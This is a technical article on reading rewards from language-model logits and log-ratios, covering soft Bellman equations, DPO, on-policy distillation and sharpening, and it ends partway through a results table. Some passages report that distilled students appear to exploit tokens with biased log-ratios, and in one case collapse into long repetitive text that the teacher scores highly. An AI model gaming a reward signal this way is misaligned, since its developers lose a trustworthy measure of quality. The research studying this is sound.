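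Chen and colleagues also describe the recovered reward as the one with the smallest norm. An observer could adopt that as a convention, like the least-squares rule of Belomestny and colleagues, but next-token prediction does not enforce it. The first two columns of the table both come from logits with the best possible fit, and they cannot both have the smallest norm. The mistake has little effect on Chen and colleagues' method, because the reward they train with adds a shaping term containing the same soft values V with the opposite sign. V therefore cancels, leaving the log-probability and a measure of agreement with a selected set of the model's own solutions.

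In a real network, the offset comes from the architecture and the details of training. The last layer typically computes each logit by taking the dot product of a vector that represents the text and a vector for the token. Adding the same vector to every token's vector shifts all the logits in a state equally, by an amount that depends on the state. If the network uses the token vectors only in this layer, its probabilities do not change.

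Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For a layer like this one, it favours the version in which the logits average zero in every state. V(s) is then minus α times the average log-probability over the vocabulary. With two tokens and α = 1, V(s) is 0.69 when the tokens are equally likely and 2.31 when one has a probability of 99%. So V would be higher where the next token is easier to predict, even if nothing good follows.

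The offset can even affect the totals if the calculation is not a plain sum. In their experiments, Li and colleagues multiply each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the response, reasoning that earlier tokens influence later ones. The weight falls by 5% per token in some experiments, and in others by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03 at the fiftieth token. The soft values then no longer cancel, because V(s) enters two neighbouring rewards with different weights.

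With weights of 1 and 0.95 in the weather example, "Very warm" scores 1.00 higher than "Rather cold" under the first set of logits and 0.75 higher under the second. Adding more than 20 to the first set's logits after "Very" would reverse the ranking. The scores in these experiments therefore depend partly on the offset, and the guarantee Li and colleagues prove for plain sums does not apply to them.

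### Making logits usable as Q-values

The offset also causes a problem when training a language model by Q-learning on a supplied reward. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) consider training with a KL penalty towards a reference model. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. But the reference model's logits, used as Q-values, do not satisfy the Bellman equation. Without discounting, the squared error at each token before the last is proportional to (V(s′) − V(s))².

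For the token "Very" in the weather example, the error is 1.2 with the first set of logits and 37 with the second. Training would act to reduce these errors even though the policy needs no correction. Clavier and colleagues expect this to push the model away from the reference, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

Their solution is to apply the Bellman equation to differences from the reference. Let ℓ and ℓ₀ be the logits of the trained and reference models, and let v and v₀ be the logarithms of their summed exponentials. Without discounting, the equation for every token before the last is

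α(ℓ(s,a) − ℓ₀(s,a)) = r(s,a) + α(v(s′) − v₀(s′)).

At the last token, the right-hand side is just the reward. If all rewards are zero and ℓ = ℓ₀, both sides are zero, so training starts from a solution. An offset in the reference logits also no longer matters, because the trained logits can include the same offset, which then cancels from both sides. Clavier and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution ℓ, whose softmax is the optimal policy. The quantity α(ℓ − ℓ₀) is then a proper Q-value for the supplied reward.

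In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the offset by using log-probabilities. They train models on programming problems, with a reward of 0 if the program passes all tests and −1 otherwise. To calculate the value of a partial response, they subtract the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's for each token so far, sum the differences, multiply by α, and add an initial value for the prompt. They estimate this initial value before training from 800 sampled responses per prompt.

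Values built this way satisfy a soft Bellman equation at every token before the last, whatever the network's parameters, because the trained model's probabilities sum to one. Training only has to make the value of the complete response match its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the two match for every response, all the intermediate values are correct too.

Both methods work because someone supplies the reward. *ShiQ* uses the Bellman equation to tie the level of the logits in one state to the level in the next. *Soft Policy Optimization* ties the levels together using the knowledge that all reward comes at the end. Next-token prediction provides neither a reward nor knowledge of when it arrives, so the observer has to set the level by convention.

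Training can also make the offset carry information. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) uses the softmax's extra degree of freedom to define an energy function, a score for how well a piece of text fits together. This requires an additional training objective, so it does not apply to the logits of an ordinary language model.

### From a reward to next-token probabilities

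The calculation also works in the other direction, from scores to probabilities. Any function R that scores complete responses defines a distribution in which each response has probability proportional to exp(R). Researchers call this an energy-based model, with −R as the energy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the soft-optimal policy in the same way, as an energy-based model over single actions with −Q as the energy.

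Blondel and colleagues show that every such model over responses has an equivalent next-token model. The probability of a partial response is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions. The probability of the next token is therefore the share of that sum which remains after appending it. With α = 1 and a reward r for each token that adds up to R, the logits are

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′),

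where V(s′) is zero if a is the end token. This is the soft Bellman equation, which they derive from the chain rule of probability without mentioning an agent. A reward that only scores complete responses fits in too, by giving the whole score to the last token and zero to the others.

The resulting next-token probabilities depend on later rewards. Suppose a response can open with either of two words, neither of which earns a reward itself, and four complete continuations follow each. One continuation of the first word contains the correct answer, as do two continuations of the second. A correct answer earns a reward of 3 and anything else earns zero. The summed exponentials of the rewards are e³ + 3 = 23.1 after the first word and 2e³ + 2 = 42.2 after the second, so the model picks the second word 65% of the time.

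Blondel and colleagues dispute the claim, made by some researchers, that next-token prediction is inherently short-sighted. They argue that the best possible next-token model and the best possible energy-based model reach the same loss on the same data and assign the same probabilities. They checked this on artificial languages with few enough possible responses to sum over all of them. In these tests, the two kinds of model also had similar losses throughout training. In their view, models fail to plan because they do not reach the minimum of the objective, not because of the objective itself.

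The result holds for functions that can take any value for any text. A real network has to approximate V(s′) from the text so far, which is hard because V(s′) summarises every possible continuation. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, reading token rewards from logits takes about 500,000 operations, a number proportional to the vocabulary size times the length. Computing the logits exactly from a reward means summing over nearly 10⁴⁷ responses. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some Transformer can approximate the exact logits to any desired accuracy, but its internal vectors have to grow with the vocabulary.

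They also prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum length. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10, so an average response from one model could be about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the other.

Token rewards and logits correspond one-to-one, but the reward remains ambiguous. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and of 7, 6, 5 correspond to different token rewards with the same totals, and the training text cannot distinguish them. The result also does not show that writers have a reward in mind, since any policy with full support fits some reward.

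### How errors in the probabilities affect preferences

Li and colleagues accept that the true reward r* is out of reach even for someone who knows the expert's policy exactly. They therefore prove a guarantee about comparisons. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for r*, and that the probability of preferring one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry model with their total rewards under r*. For two responses to the same prompt, the preference probability computed from the endogenous reward then differs from the true one by at most

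αHε/2,

where ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token after any text. This is their Theorem 1, and the proof has four steps:

1. Because the expert is soft-optimal, the true difference in reward between the two responses is α times the difference between the expert's log-probabilities for them. The constant for the prompt cancels.
2. The endogenous difference is likewise α times the difference between the model's log-probabilities.
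3. Each response has H tokens, so the model's log-probability for it is off by at most Hε. The difference between the two responses is off by at most 2Hε.
4. The slope of the Bradley–Terry function σ is never more than ¼, so the preference probability is off by at most ¼ × α × 2Hε = αHε/2.

The bound is only useful when ε is tiny. For responses of 500 tokens and α = 1, keeping the bound below 0.1 requires ε below 0.0004, so every token probability has to be within about 0.04% of its true value. At ε = 0.002 the bound reaches 0.5, which is no better than the guarantee for a rule that always answers 50%.

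ε is a maximum over all texts and tokens, including tokens that almost nobody would write. If the expert gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in ten million, ε is at least 4.6 and the bound exceeds 1,000. Training minimises the average log loss on text that people wrote, so it does almost nothing to correct such errors, and a model can have an excellent average loss and a very large ε.

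The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, because the proof only uses errors along the two responses, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two 500-token responses then has an error with a standard deviation of 1.6. An error of that size changes the preference probability by at most 0.4, whereas the bound with ε = 0.05 gives 12.5. But the errors may well not be independent. If a model systematically assigns too little probability to a dialect, for instance, the errors add up along the response.

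The first step assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. One can compute the endogenous reward for any model, since it is just a rearrangement of the model's probabilities, but it is this assumption that connects those probabilities to something the expert values.

At α = 1, the theorem's assumptions together imply that someone comparing responses A and B should prefer A with probability π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)), where π is the expert's policy. People should therefore prefer texts in proportion to how often people write them. If writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" four times as often as with "Sydney", 80% of annotators should prefer "Canberra", but annotators who look up the answer will prefer it more often than that.

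The prediction can also go wrong when there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose 10% of writers answer a question with a bare "Yes" and 90% add an explanation, in 1,000 equally common wordings. Each explained answer has a probability of 0.09%. The endogenous reward of the bare "Yes" is 4.7 points higher than that of any one explained answer, so the formula predicts that 99% of annotators would prefer the bare "Yes". But if the writers first decided whether to explain and then chose a wording, 90% preferred to explain.

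Such a mismatch adds a separate term to the error. If the true difference in reward departs from α times the difference in the expert's log-probabilities by up to δ, the same proof gives a bound of αHε/2 + δ/4. More training text can reduce ε but does not affect δ.

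## Comparing two models: rewards from a trained model and its reference

Unlike the people who write web text, some language models have been trained to maximise a reward while staying close to a default. Developers do this using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a reference model. If the expert is a model trained this way, the soft-optimal assumption describes its training objective, and the reward is one that somebody computed.

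As shown earlier, the optimal policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability μ of each response by exp(r/α) and normalises. Taking logarithms gives

r(response) = α log(π(response)/μ(response)) + V(prompt),

where π is the trained model. Papers on language models usually write β for α and π_ref for μ. The logarithm is the log-ratio reward. V(prompt) is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so differences in log-ratio times α equal differences in reward.

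### What the reference model removes

Take the earlier example, in which a reference model gives two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer answer's reward is 2 points higher. At α = 1, training should produce these numbers:

| | Common answer | Rarer answer | Rarer minus common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 90% | 10% | |
| Trained probability | 55% | 45% | |
| Log of trained probability | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
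| Log-ratio | −0.49 | 1.51 | 2.00 |

The endogenous reward uses only the trained model's probabilities, so it recovers the combined reward r + α log μ and ranks the common answer higher. Subtracting α log μ removes the effect of how common an answer is in the reference model's text and leaves r, the part that training added.

The subtraction also corrects for multiple wordings. In another earlier example, 10% of answers were a bare "Yes" and 90% added an explanation in 1,000 equally common wordings. Suppose training gives each explained answer a reward of one point. At α = 1, the bare "Yes" falls to 3.9% and each explained answer rises from 0.090% to 0.096%. The bare "Yes" still has a log-probability 3.7 higher than any one explained answer, but its log-ratio is exactly one point lower because the number of wordings affects both models equally.

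This only works if the observer uses the same reference model μ that was used in training. With a different model μ′, the inferred reward is off by α log(μ/μ′), so the observer can mistake differences between the two references for preferences. Even with the right reference, the inferred reward leaves out whatever earlier fine-tuning instilled, unless the later reward also covers it.

One can compute a log-ratio for any two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to fine-tuned models generally, including those trained by imitation. As with the endogenous reward, the fine-tuned model is always optimal for the resulting reward, but that reward may not be the one the developers used.

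The log-ratio is also biased towards the trained model's own writing. Its average over the trained model's responses is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, which is never negative, while its average over the reference's responses is never positive. The trained model's text therefore gets a higher average score than the reference's text, even if training made the model worse.

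### Why the formula holds only approximately

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula follows from the objective, not from any training algorithm. It therefore describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice of taking small gradient steps, each estimated with an approximate method such as PPO or GRPO. The paper also allows the penalty weight to be zero, in which case the formula does not apply.

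Training usually stops before the model reaches the optimal policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, α is 0.1, and the model starts at 20% accuracy. The optimal policy has an accuracy above 99.9%. If the developers stop at 60%, the log-odds of a correct answer have risen by 1.8 instead of 10, so the formula gives a reward difference of 0.18 instead of 1. Under the idealised training that Tan and Hong analyse, stopping early changes only the scale of the extracted rewards, because the model passes through the optimal policies for higher temperatures during training.

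Ordinary gradient steps can distort the ranking too. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 20% and 2%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 78%. At the optimum, both correct answers have the same log-ratio. But the gradient for an answer's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so the first step raises the common correct answer's logit ten times as much as the rare one's. If training stopped there, the rare answer would seem to have a lower reward.

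PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, in the favoured direction, moving it further in that round no longer improves the objective. Tokens whose probabilities must change the most therefore take the most rounds.

Finally, the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training cannot adjust the probability of each response separately. If training makes long proofs more likely, it may also make long answers to simple questions more likely, and the log-ratio will then include this side effect as if it were part of the reward.

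### Direct preference optimisation

The log-ratio became popular as a way to train models rather than to interpret them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to train on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Computing V(prompt) means summing over all possible responses, which is too expensive. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so V(prompt) cancels:

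P(A preferred to B) = σ(α log(π(A)/μ(A)) − α log(π(B)/μ(B))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts π to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices under this formula. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current log-ratio ranks wrongly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also prove that the log-ratio can represent any reward, up to a function of the prompt that affects neither preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO therefore loses no generality in principle by using the log-ratio, but small preferences can require large changes in probability. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, the rewards of A and B differ by one point. At α = 0.1, the odds of A against B must then become about 22,000 times what they were in the reference model. If training changes the odds by less than this, the reward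 difference computed from the log-ratio will be too small.

### Rewards for single tokens

The original version of DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived a version for individual tokens. At the optimum,

α log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Each token's log-ratio is therefore its reward plus a potential-shaping term. The arbitrary offset in the logits is no longer a problem, because the log-ratio uses probabilities. But an observer still can't tell which tokens the reward was for.

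In the earlier example with two opening words, a correct answer earns 3 points, and the second word has twice as many correct continuations as the first. If the reference model picks evenly at both steps and α = 1, the opening words have log-ratios of −0.35 and 0.26, although neither earns any reward. These log-ratios are useful for training because they show where the chance of a correct answer changed, but they are not evidence that the developers rewarded the second word.

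Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also found that the choice of reference can make log-ratios decline during training. The bias described above may explain this. If the annotators' preferred responses resemble the reference model's own output, their average log-ratio starts at zero and is almost bound to fall. DPO can still succeed if the log-ratios of the rejected responses fall further.

### Distillation as reward maximisation

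In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model computes the probability of each token in them. Training then reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is reinforcement learning on a log-ratio reward. The divergence is the average of log π_student − log π_teacher over the student's responses. Adding and subtracting log μ turns minimising it into maximising

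E[log(π_teacher/μ)] − KL(π_student from μ).

This holds for any reference μ, because μ cancels, so the success of ordinary distillation is no evidence that the log-ratio is a good reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues made the reference matter by multiplying the reward by λ. The best student policy is then proportional to μ(π_teacher/μ)^λ. If the teacher is soft-optimal at temperature α, this is the soft-optimal policy for the same reward at temperature α/λ. When λ > 1, this temperature is lower, so the student can outperform a teacher that was held back by its KL penalty. In the example with two answers, the teacher gives the better answer 45% of the time, and the best student would give it 58% of the time at λ = 1.25 and 69% at λ = 1.5.

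They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on maths problems and one on coding problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution, and then distilled each copy back into the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four maths and three coding benchmarks:

| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
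| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the maths teacher to only 46.9%, so the teacher's shorter training does not explain the gain. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratios are extreme because of bias.

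When the teacher is larger than the student, the reference can be either the student's starting point or the teacher's. The log-ratio isolates what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning only when the reference is the teacher's starting point. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's starting point gave better results in both maths and code, as expected from the formula.

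However, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, found that students trained on scaled log-ratios did worse than their teachers on all four model pairs they tried, including one based on Qwen3-4B. They attribute this to noise, because training estimates the extra reward from one sampled token at a time. The variance this adds grows with (λ − 1)², so it is four times as large at λ = 1.5 as at λ = 1.25. When they instead moved the student's internal representations along the difference between the teacher and its starting point, the student approached or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on every pair. If they are right about the noise, the difference between the two models contains useful information, but sampled log-ratios are a poor way to extract it.

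### Transferring what a small model learned

If the log-ratio captures a reward, it should also help models other than the one it came from. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, tested this with a small teacher. Reinforcement learning had raised R1-Distill-1.5B from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and the resulting model is called JustRL-1.5B. They used the log-ratio of these two models as a reward for other students, with a KL penalty towards each student's own starting point:

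| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Two of these students were already better than the teacher, so imitating it cannot explain their gains. Ordinary distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered R1-Distill-7B to about 50%. This is the best evidence here that a log-ratio can contain something reusable. The reusable part may not be a reward for correctness itself, since habits such as checking each step could also help all of these models.

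The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs for R1-Distill-7B and 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training the small model and transferring the result gave the larger model higher accuracy than training it directly for the same number of steps.

The log-ratio equals r/α plus a constant, and the teacher's α cannot be determined from the two models. Feng and colleagues therefore could not set the student's KL penalty in advance, so they adjusted it during training.

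A higher log-ratio also did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Training Qwen3-1.7B on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the teacher's direction than training on 2,000 tokens, but its average score on two years of AIME problems was lower (45.6% against 48.8%). Feng and colleagues think that late in a long response, the student's text is unusual for both small models. The log-ratio then compares two poorly estimated probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in ten million, the log-ratio is 2.3, even though neither model learned much about such text.

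### When distillation collapses

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful case with a failed one, using AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

| | JustRL-1.5B teaching R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 39.3% | 19.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 20.9% → 37.1% | 0.2% → 5.4% |
| Student's responses cut off at the length limit | 12.5% → 16.5% | 4.1% → 99.4% |
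| Student's responses with severe repetition | 0% → 0% | 4.2% → 38.0% |

Only 2.1% of Qwen3-4B's own responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Its student learned to write text that Qwen3-4B scores highly but would rarely write.

To find out why, Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's own, averaged over tokens. In the successful case, the teacher is the student after reinforcement learning, so this score is the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting point. Correct responses and shorter ones tended to rank higher. In the failed case, the two models differ in size and training history, so the formula gives no reason to expect their log-ratio to measure quality. The top-ranked tenth of responses were almost never correct, and many were long and repetitive. This is probably because repetition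 is easy to predict once it has started, so even a teacher that would never start repeating itself gives the next repetition a high probability.

The same teacher did better when Cui and colleagues changed the responses it scored. Leaving out responses that hit the length limit raised the student's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, and starting from a fine-tuned student raised it to 16.4%. Distillation between unrelated models doesn't always collapse, either. Yang, Liu and colleagues used ordinary distillation from a 30-billion-parameter teacher to raise Qwen3-1.7B from 8.8% to 23.1% on their maths benchmarks.

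Even in the successful case, distillation did not help the model solve any new AIME problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original R1-Distill-1.5B solved 73 problems, including all 65 that the distilled version solved. Distillation mostly made correct answers easier to sample, which fits the formula, where training reweights what a model can already produce.

### Judging unfamiliar text

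A reward model has to score responses that it did not see in training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared log-ratios with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both started from the same language models and trained on the same preferences with the same loss. The table shows how often each ranked the preferred response higher, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

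| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness on reworded text by the log-ratio's dependence on particular tokens. They prove this for a simple case, in which every response is a single token and training changes only the vectors that the last layer uses to compute logits:

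1. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, log π(A) − log π(B) is the difference between their logits, because the softmax's denominator cancels.
2. A training step on this pair therefore changes only the vectors for A and B.
3. Tokens that appear in no training pair keep their original logits. Their log-probabilities change only through the denominator, by the same amount for each.
4. Any two such tokens therefore always have equal log-ratios, so the log-ratio ranks them no better than chance.

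An ordinary reward model can still rank these tokens correctly if the network represents good answers similarly.

In practice, training can make the log-ratio worse than chance at ranking paraphrases. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Ordinary reward models and the log-ratio both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models remained perfect, while the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one expression of agreement can lower the probability of other words that would fit in its place, including synonyms.

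Some researchers had suggested that log-ratios do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log-ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although the same model never produced a correct route. This is possible because correct routes can become more probable relative to the reference model while remaining extremely rare. Removing the reference model did not close the accuracy gap either, so subtracting its log-probability does not explain the gap.

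These log-ratios came from training on preferences, so the percentages may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning. But any reward computed from next-token probabilities depends on the exact wording. The log-ratio's advantage on maths and code after training on chat remains unexplained.

### Recovering a known training reward

The most direct test of the formula is to train a model on a known reward and check whether an observer can recover it. The ranking by Cui and colleagues comes close to this test, because JustRL-1.5B was rewarded for correct answers during reinforcement learning and its log-ratio favoured them. But the ranking compared the log-ratio with correctness only across groups of responses, and the log-ratio also favoured shorter responses, which suggests that it measured more than correctness.

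Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a known reward with a different method. They used PPO to train two small language models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid text that a classifier scored as toxic. Then they fitted a new reward to score non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original model by a margin. The new reward classified toxic text correctly 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. In a simpler test with single adjectives, its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match.

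These accuracies probably overstate how much the method learned from the trained models. Joselowitz and colleagues sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting, so the method could learn to recognise toxic text from the sorting alone. The trained model still mattered to some extent, because accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50% when the original training had gone badly.

They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. But rewards saved at different points during fitting could classify text about equally well and still assign very different scores. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength,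 because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. However, good classification is not enough for an auditor to identify which reward the original developers used.

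## What happens when extracted rewards are used to judge and train models

The endogenous reward of Li and colleagues comes from a single model, without a reference model. Developers can use it to pick the better of two responses, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. When a model is trained on this reward, it learns from its own probabilities. In one case this is circular, and training returns the original model. In all other cases, the effect depends on how much weight the training puts on entropy.

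### How a model changes when trained on its own reward

A response's total endogenous reward is α log π(response) plus a constant for the prompt. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(total reward/β), which is

π(response)^(α/β).

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Entropy weight β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
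|---|---|---|---|
| α | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α/2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| α/10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When β = α, the answer probabilities don't change. A smaller β shifts probability from rare answers to common ones, and with no entropy bonus (β = 0) only the most probable answer remains. The ranking of the answers stays the same for any β above zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They analyse training with a KL penalty towards the original model, which adds one to the exponent. With α = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to π^(1 + 1/β), so even a strong penalty sharpens the model a little. Li and colleagues trained with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which gives an exponent of 101. If one response starts out 10% more probable than another, the optimal policy makes it about 15,000 times as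 probable, though real training usually stops long before this point.

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training would achieve nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. This is true if the first round had no regularisation, because only one response is then left. But with a KL penalty at β = α, each round squares the probabilities and renormalises them, so the first answer in the example would rise from 50% to 66%, then 87%, then 98%.

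### What sharpening can add

Huang and colleagues stress that a model cannot gain information by training on its own output. It can still contain information that is hard to use. For example, computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

The usual shortcut for finding the most probable response is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose a response opens with "Perhaps" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with "No" 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. Greedy decoding picks "Perhaps" and produces a response with probability 20%, although the response that starts with "No" has probability 40%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if that response has a probability above 50%.

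Drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the most probable one sharpens a model's outputs without any training. In tests across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding. On MATH, a set of competition problems, correct responses from the model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved the models, so training can replace some of the repeated sampling.

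The number of samples needed to find the most likely response grows in inverse proportion to its probability. If that probability is 1%, 50 samples miss it 61% of the time. A response of 500 tokens that each have a probability of 98% comes up only about once in 24,000 samples. The experiment therefore shows that the more likely responses among 50 samples are often better, but it provides little evidence about the most likely response overall, which unregularised training aims for.

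### Whether the likeliest response is the best

If the expert is soft-optimal, the most likely response is also the one with the highest reward. The results on MATH fit this prediction. One plausible reason is that correct solutions resemble each other more than incorrect ones do.

In writing, by contrast, the most probable text can be very different from the writer's usual work. Suppose a good writer chooses an unexpected word one time in five. The most likely 100-word text has no unexpected words, but this writer would produce such a text only about twice in ten billion attempts.

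Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, had three language models pick out the best-written sentences in 10,000 texts, then compared the probabilities of those sentences with the rest. The average log-probability per token was −1.11 for the chosen sentences and −1.08 for the others, so the others had a slightly higher reward on average. When the researchers instead selected the same number of sentences from each text by highest reward, they found only 20.7% of the judges' choices. The judges were models rather than human readers, but the result does not support the idea that the most likely sentence is the best.

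Sharpening also favours answers that have few possible wordings, because it acts on each wording separately. In the earlier example, 10% of writers answered with a bare "Yes" and the rest explained in many different wordings. Squaring the probabilities raises the bare "Yes" to 93%.

### The claim that training corrects accumulated errors

Li and colleagues give another reason to expect improvement. A model that imitates text can make an early mistake, which leads to unfamiliar text and further mistakes. In their Theorem 2, they assume a soft-optimal expert and a true reward between 0 and 1 for each token. They compare the expert's expected total reward with that of the imitator and that of the policy that maximises the endogenous reward without regularisation.

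For responses of H tokens, the imitator loses at most about 0.7H²ε and the trained policy at most 2αHε, where ε is again the largest gap between the expert's and the imitator's log-probabilities. With H = 500, ε = 0.0004 and α = 1, these bounds are 71 and 0.4 points out of a possible 500. The second bound holds because, apart from a constant, the endogenous total for any response is off by at most αHε, so choosing the response with the highest total loses at most twice that.

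A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss, and the bound for the imitator is loose. The same assumptions give a better one:

1. If all log-probabilities are within ε, the KL divergence for each token is at most ε²/2.
2. Over a whole response, it is at most Hε²/2.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any set of responses then differ by at most ε√H/2.
4. The total reward is at most H, so the imitator loses at most H^1.5 × ε/2.

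In the example this is 2.2 points, not 71. (The published proof also omits a square root at the third step, although its bound is still true.)

The comparison also counts only reward, whereas the theorem assumes an expert who maximises reward plus entropy. On that combined objective, the imitator's shortfall is exactly α times its KL divergence from the expert, and is at most αHε²/2. In the example, this is 0.00004 points, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

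The predicted gain also does not depend on the imitator making mistakes. If the imitator copies the expert perfectly, ε = 0 and both bounds are zero. Even then, if the expert gives the three answers above with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, always choosing the first earns 0.34 more reward than the expert's average at α = 1. This gain comes from removing the expert's randomness, and is real only if that randomness was a mistake.

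Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether the loss from imitation has to grow quadratically with the horizon H. They study how the loss depends on H and on the number of demonstrations n when the learner minimises log loss, as in language model training. Their main idea is to consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, so a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's data also rarely disagrees when it acts alone.

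For a deterministic expert, the loss is then at most proportional to the range of the total reward divided by n. This bound grows linearly with H if every token can earn a point, but does not grow with H if the whole response earns a single point. These results require a model class that includes the expert and whose complexity does not grow with H. Foster and colleagues expect the second condition to hold when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does.

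People who write text are not deterministic, and the loss can be larger for random experts. With a reward for every token, it can grow like H/√n, so doubling the length H takes four times as many demonstrations n to keep the loss the same. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in the worst case, though it can be avoided if the expert can recover from bad actions at a small loss. Their lower bound does not contradict Theorem 2, because they do not assume that the expert is soft-optimal for the reward.

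With a single reward for the whole response, the loss again does not depend on H, even for random experts. Maths benchmarks score only the final answer, so length alone gives no reason to expect training on the endogenous reward to remove errors.

### Judging responses

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward as a judge on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The table compares it with two trained reward models, including the one with the highest average among those they listed:

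| | Endogenous reward | Skywork (8 billion parameters) | Nemotron (340 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
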